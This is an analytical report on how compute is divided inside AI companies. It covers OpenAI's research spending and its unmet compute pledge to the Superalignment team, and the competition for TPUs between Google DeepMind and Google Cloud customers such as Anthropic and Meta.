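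Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI's final runs came to 9.6 percent of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, with final runs at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. The OpenAI figure relies on projections for the end of 2024. It also measures spending, which doesn't quite match the amount of computing done, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

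Much of the other 90 percent may have gone to experiments preparing for the next flagship, the kind of work that Dai says gets chips at Google, so the share is not evidence that individual researchers were free to pursue their own ideas. Nobody has published how much was left for ideas unrelated to OpenAI's main models.

A figure of about 10 percent also does not conflict with Dai's account of a quarter-long pause. In a hypothetical case, a run that uses 8 percent of a year's compute in four months takes 24 percent of the compute available in those months. If a pool for individual researchers normally held 30 percent, and leaders took all the chips for the run from it, the pool would shrink by four-fifths. A modest share of the annual total can therefore take most of the least protected allocation.

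The comparison is also becoming outdated. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. It may now divide the money differently.

### Compute for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was forming a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Over the following four years, it promised, 20 percent of the compute it had obtained so far would go to the problem.

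Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got close to the promised 20 percent. It received far less in OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned the team down. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 that month. It did not respond to Kahn's questions. The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary in Tech Brew.

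The promise was vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had delivered a quarter of the promised amount each year while its total compute tripled annually, the team's share of the total would have been 5 percent in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second and about 0.2 percent in the fourth. Kahn's sources said the team did not receive anything close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute either, so the wording does not excuse the shortfall.

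Much less is known about Google DeepMind. In the Bloomberg report, neither Google nor the former researchers say what share goes to safety research, and Google's statement does not mention safety separately. Any such figure would depend heavily on what counted as safety work. Post-training that teaches Gemini to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it is also part of making the product and presumably shares Gemini's priority.

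Research on controlling far more capable future models is less useful for the next release. If Dai's description applies to safety teams, that research would depend on the pool that shrinks during large runs, unless Google protects a separate allocation for it. The best-documented recent departure from the safety team is that of Alex Turner, who resigned in June 2026 after more than two years there. According to Nolan, he left over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, not over chips, so his resignation does not help settle whether safety research has a protected allocation.

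## Google DeepMind and Google Cloud's customers, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has to ration chips among its researchers more strictly when it gets fewer of them. The laboratory shares Google's machines with products such as Search and YouTube, and with customers of Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies. Some of those customers, above all Anthropic, build models that compete with Gemini.

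### How Pichai divides the compute

In April 2026, Pichai told Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, that Google had always had a compute budget but that compute for AI was now "acutely constrained". He was setting aside an hour a week to look at how much compute each project and team used, and he hoped AI would soon help him do this.

In the weekly hour, Google can only adjust a plan it made long before. Pichai said in October on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead and that its supply in 2026 came from decisions he made in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). The Cloud team draws up a plan based on forecasts, signs of demand and existing contracts, and Google funds it alongside a plan for its own needs.

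Pichai has named two priorities in this process. In April he called anything Google had promised a customer by contract "sacrosanct". In October he said that Google DeepMind's research and frontier models get compute first, and that Google then plans for its other businesses. He called having enough compute to stay at the frontier non-negotiable, 龙 reports in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, and said that Cloud was giving up short-term revenue as a result. He did not say how much revenue, or what share of the compute Google DeepMind receives.

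Google DeepMind may need far fewer chips to stay at the frontier than it would like to have. Google's leaders decide how many are enough, and Pichai thinks some scarcity is good for AI researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms. Giving frontier models priority is also consistent with researchers' complaints about access to chips for other work.

At Google's cloud conference in April, Pichai said that half of the company's capital spending was going towards Cloud, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. This is the closest Google has come to publishing how it divides its chips. Google then planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, so Cloud's half would be about $90 billion. Cloud's share of the chips can't be calculated from this figure, because capital spending also covers buildings and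 ordinary servers, and Cloud runs Gemini for business customers on some of its machines.

### What Google has promised its customers

Committed capacity is compute that Google Cloud has promised to customers by contract. The largest known commitments are to Anthropic. Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. The deal also gives Anthropic five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years and the use of up to one million seventh-generation chips. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they need, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

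A separate arrangement through Broadcom, which manufactures TPUs with Google, covers another 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic from 2027. Anthropic was already receiving one gigawatt in 2026. Meta signed a TPU deal in early 2026, but The Next Web doesn't give its size. These terms come from a journalist's summary, and the "up to" figures are maximums that Anthropic may never reach.

Google Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, had reached $514 billion when Alphabet reported its second-quarter results for 2026. Cloud's revenue that quarter was $24.8 billion, so the backlog equalled about five years of sales at that rate. The backlog covers everything Cloud sells, not just AI chips.

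Google rents out TPUs in its own data centres and has begun to sell customers complete systems that run in other companies' buildings. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, told Stratechery that the machines are identical and that the chips come from the same global allocation.

Customers who want more capacity than Google has promised them compete for what is left. Pichai said in October that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, and that Google had leased short-term capacity over the previous year to help some customers. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google had also agreed to pay SpaceX for compute.

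Constantin also cites a June Financial Times report that Google had limited Meta's use of Gemini because it could not supply as much compute as Meta wanted. Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and scams. Several other customers faced limits too. Google and Meta declined to comment, and the article does not say that Google broke a contract. If the limits applied only to use beyond what Google had promised, they fit Pichai's account of how the system works.

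### How first call and binding contracts can both hold

First call for the laboratory and unbreakable contracts for customers look like conflicting promises. An invented example shows how Google could keep both.

Suppose that in 2025 Google plans 100 units of compute for 2027. The laboratory asks first and gets 35. Cloud signs contracts for 40, Google's products get 15, and 10 stay uncommitted for Cloud to sell closer to 2027. In 2027, the laboratory needs more than it asked for.

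| Invented situation | Laboratory | Cloud contracts | Products | Left for new Cloud sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 35 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Laboratory needs 8 more | 43 | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| Laboratory needs 15 more | 45, still 5 short | 40 | 15 | 0 |

If the laboratory needs eight more units, it takes them from the uncommitted ones and Cloud loses the chance to sell them. This is presumably what Pichai means by "forgoing short-term revenues". If it needs 15, its first call on the uncommitted units gets it only ten. Google cannot take the other five from customers with contracts, but it could give its own products fewer units, lease machines from another company or make the laboratory wait.

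Google DeepMind's priority therefore matters most while Google is drawing up the plan. After that, it applies only to uncommitted units. If Cloud had signed contracts for 48 units instead of 40, Google DeepMind would have had the same priority but only two spare units to claim.

The laboratory also has to know its needs years in advance. Pichai said the surge in work by AI agents had not happened even a year before the October interview, and that every company now wished it had planned for twice as much compute. A laboratory with priority for compute in 2024 could have used that priority only to secure what it then expected to need.

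### The argument that Cloud won

SemiAnalysis thinks Google signed far too many contracts. Two months before Pichai's October interview, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues argued in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026) that Gemini and Google Cloud had long fought over compute and that Kurian had won.

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20 percent of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will be sold directly to Anthropic. This excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents, and many hundreds of thousands more that Google has committed to rent to Anthropic and Meta. By the end of 2027, SemiAnalysis expects Google Cloud to earn more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI and another $120 billion from TPU sales. It puts Gemini's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $12 billion. All of these figures come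 from SemiAnalysis's own models.

The TPU sales probably overlap heavily with the Broadcom arrangement. SemiAnalysis puts the price of TPU systems at about $35 billion per gigawatt, so 3.5 gigawatts would cost about $122 billion.

Kan and colleagues object to the terms on which Google sold compute as well as the amount. They write that Meta and SpaceX sell spare compute on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers, whereas Google sold compute to Gemini's fiercest competitors on long contracts. In the invented example, the right to recall five of Cloud's 40 units would have covered the laboratory's shortfall. But customers would presumably pay less for compute that Google could recall, and Anthropic could hardly plan a long training run on chips it might lose halfway through.

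Google DeepMind could have more chips than before even if the 20 percent estimate of Anthropic's share is right. If Google's TPU shipments doubled and it sold a fifth of them, it would still have 60 percent more new chips for all its other uses. The laboratory might be falling behind rivals that are growing even faster, but Anthropic's share alone is not enough to tell.

The revenue comparison is also somewhat unfair to Gemini, because it sets Gemini's sales in mid-2026 against a forecast for Cloud a year and a half later. It appears to leave out Gemini's contribution to Search, which uses the model to write answers.

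Kan and colleagues point out that growth in developers' direct use of Gemini slowed from 60 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 38 percent in the second. Use rose by six billion tokens a minute each quarter, from 10 billion to 16 billion and then to 22 billion. That growth is steady, but a company in a booming market would hope for it to accelerate.

### Whether outside sales help Gemini

Kurian had answered this kind of criticism in April. He told Stratechery that it was "overly simplistic" to think that giving compute to one part of the business means taking it from another.

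He argued that selling TPUs brings in money for research, and that making more of them gets Google better terms from suppliers, which lowers the cost of every chip. Google can also sell outside customers time on chips that would otherwise be idle at night, when fewer people use Search and the Gemini app. When Google sells systems for other companies' data centres, it receives cash without paying to build a site of its own.

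Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $3.59 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is about 25% of the average quarterly spending on equipment and buildings that Google planned in April.

But spending more money cannot quickly increase the supply of chips. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that a fundamental constraint was the production of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. He also said that the leading memory makers could not greatly increase their output in the short term. He thought the power problem was easier to solve, although he worried about permits and the pace of construction.

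The strength of Kurian's argument depends on which of these shortages is tightest. If chips and memory are the bottleneck, Google DeepMind loses each TPU that goes to Anthropic, because both draw on the same allocation. If Google has run out of buildings or electricity, selling a chip to run elsewhere takes almost nothing from the laboratory, since Google could not have run it anyway. Pichai's remarks suggest that chips and memory matter more in 2026 and 2027. The funding argument is more convincing for later years, because today's profits can pay for orders that suppliers will fill then.

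The night-time sales are easier to defend, because chips that are free only at night are of little use for a large training run. But researchers could use them for small experiments, which are the projects that run short of chips when Gemini needs more.

Kurian has considerable influence over the outcome because his team supplies the infrastructure for all of Alphabet and also runs the cloud business. He said executives meet regularly to balance their priorities, sometimes with Pichai, who also controls the plan.

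### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google published messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai and responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

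Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers. Pichai wrote that Google would be a founding investor and "Cloud partner". Dean, whose memo had complained that Google scattered its chips and people, will therefore probably use Google's machines as an outside customer.

In their messages, neither Pichai nor Hassabis gave compute as a reason for the changes. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role focused on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture. Companies rarely announce an internal defeat, so the omission is weak evidence that compute wasn't a reason.

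Kan and colleagues nevertheless read the announcement as a victory for Kurian, calling it clear in one place and only likely in another. The messages do not mention him or give him a new role. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai, so Pichai still settles disputes between the laboratory and Cloud.

Seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development spoke to Reuters, and their accounts linked the reorganisation to Gemini's performance and Google's effort to regain the lead. Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding, according to the Reuters report, which The Business Times carried as *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). SemiAnalysis had concluded almost the opposite, that Google had given up on competing at the frontier.

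### Gemini 4 and the SemiAnalysis forecast

Kan and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Pro arguably the best model in the world when it came out in November 2025. By August 2026 they ranked Gemini eighth or ninth, said Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, and put the chance of Google ever leading again at zero. They did not expect Gemini 4 to change this. In July, Pichai had conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but rejected the claim that it was losing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google is not losing the AI race*.

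Google released Gemini 4 Argon around the end of September. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial news site that published 龙's article, reported on 1 October that Argon had the best results yet on several measures. The next day, *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) presented Gemini 4 as a comeback. In late October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which *‘Pulling Out All the Stops’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) described as part of a push to stay level with Anthropic and OpenAI.

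Argon also attracted heavy use, processing almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as Gemini 3 had in the same period. That is 5.8 billion tokens a minute, or roughly a quarter of the rate that SemiAnalysis gave for developers' direct use of all Gemini models in the second quarter. But Google launched Argon at about a fifth of its competitors' prices, so the total partly reflects the low price. As some evidence of quality, Pichai said that the share of code changes Google's engineers had to reverse fell by about a third within four weeks.

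Argon's popularity made the shortage worse. According to Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, Pichai said Google was short of capacity while serving the demand. Chips used to answer a successful model's users are unavailable for training its successor. Google DeepMind would face a version of this conflict even if Google had no cloud customers.

SemiAnalysis was wrong to put Gemini's chances at zero. Within two months Google again had one of the strongest public models, and Argon was ahead on several measures. But Gemini 4 has not clearly regained the overall lead that Gemini 3 Pro arguably held, so a milder forecast that Google would struggle to return to first place could still prove right.

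Kan and colleagues' forecast for Cloud has been much more accurate. They expected growth to accelerate and profit margins to stay in the mid to high 30s. Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent in the third quarter, up from 82 percent in the second, and its operating margin was 36 percent. Sales of TPU systems contributed to this growth. SemiAnalysis estimated these sales at $1.2 billion in the second quarter. Without them, Cloud would have grown by about 73 percent that quarter.

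Gemini recovered in the same months that Cloud's growth accelerated, which is evidence against the view that one could succeed only at the other's expense. The evidence is early, because Google must have assigned most of the chips that trained Argon before many of the disputed TPUs shipped. The direct sales to Anthropic continue until the end of 2027, and the Broadcom arrangement starts only that year. The models Google trains in 2027 will be a harder test of whether it kept enough chips for itself.
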